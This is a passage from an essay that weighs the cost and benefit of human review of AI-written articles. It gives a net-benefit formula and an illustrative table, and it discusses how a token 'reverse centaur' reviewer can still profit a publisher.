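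Doctorow's examples are cases where review failed or where he expects it to fail, so they can't show how common reverse centaurs are. A publisher could find out whether it employs one by planting errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. These errors should be rare, because a reviewer who expects one in every other article will look harder than usual. It also matters whether the reviewer can stop publication, and what happens to the schedule when they do.

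The European exemption partly answers Doctorow's objection. It requires the reviewer to examine the text, not just sign off on it. It also allows a company to hold editorial responsibility, so the reviewer need not be the one who takes the blame.

### A cost test for review

Whether review is worth paying for depends on what it prevents and what it costs. For each item,

net benefit = f × c × D − T − (1 − f) × s × L.

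Here f is the chance that the item has a serious fault, c is the chance that the reviewer catches such a fault, D is the damage avoided by catching it, and T is the cost of the reviewer's time. The last term is the cost of spoiling good work, where s is the chance that the reviewer damages or wrongly rejects a sound item and L is the average loss when that happens. This is the rescue-and-spoil condition expressed in money. A reviewer can therefore lower the average quality of the work and still be worth the salary if the few faults they catch are expensive enough.

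The figures in this example are illustrative. A publisher produces 1,000 AI-written articles, of which 20 contain a serious fault, and each fault that gets through costs $2,000 in corrections, refunds and legal fees. A reviewer earns $40 an hour and spoils 3% of the sound articles, at a cost of $50 each. The reviewer catches 60% of the faults when given 15 minutes per article, but only 10% when given three minutes. In the last two rows of the table, an AI checker has already removed 14 of the 20 faults, and the reviewer catches 60% of the other six.

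| Review | Damage avoided per article | Reviewer's time | Good work spoiled | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $24.00 | $10.00 | $1.47 | +$12.53 |
| 3 minutes | $4.00 | $2.00 | $1.47 | +$0.53 |
| 15 minutes, after an AI check | $7.20 | $10.00 | $1.49 | −$4.29 |
| The same, with damage of $20,000 per fault | $72.00 | $10.00 | $1.49 | +$60.51 |

Careful review saves much more than it costs if the alternative is no check at all. After an AI checker has run, the same reviewer costs more than they save, even though they are just as good at finding the faults that remain. To measure what a person adds, a publisher should therefore compare the reviewer with the best automatic check it could run, as in the tests of selection and editing. The 60% in the third row may be too high, because the faults that an AI checker misses could also be the hardest for people to find.

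The result changes again when more is at stake. After the AI check, careful review breaks even when a fault would cost about $3,200. A fault would probably cost far more than that in an article that accuses a named person of a crime, and far less in a list of picnic recipes. It therefore makes more sense to spend an hour reviewing the accusation and no time on the recipes than to spend 15 minutes on every article. The publisher can also count other benefits where they apply, such as a copyright it expects to use or the value of avoiding an AI label, but three minutes of review per article is unlikely to secure either.

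The three-minute review also shows how a company can profit from a reverse centaur. The reviewer misses 18 of the 20 faults, and the company gains only 53 cents per article. But suppose that having someone to blame spares the company a tenth of the damage from the missed faults. This saves another $3.60 per article, almost as much as the company saves from the faults the reviewer catches. The company then has good reason to keep the reviewer but little reason to allow more time, while the 18 missed faults still harm readers and the people named in the articles.
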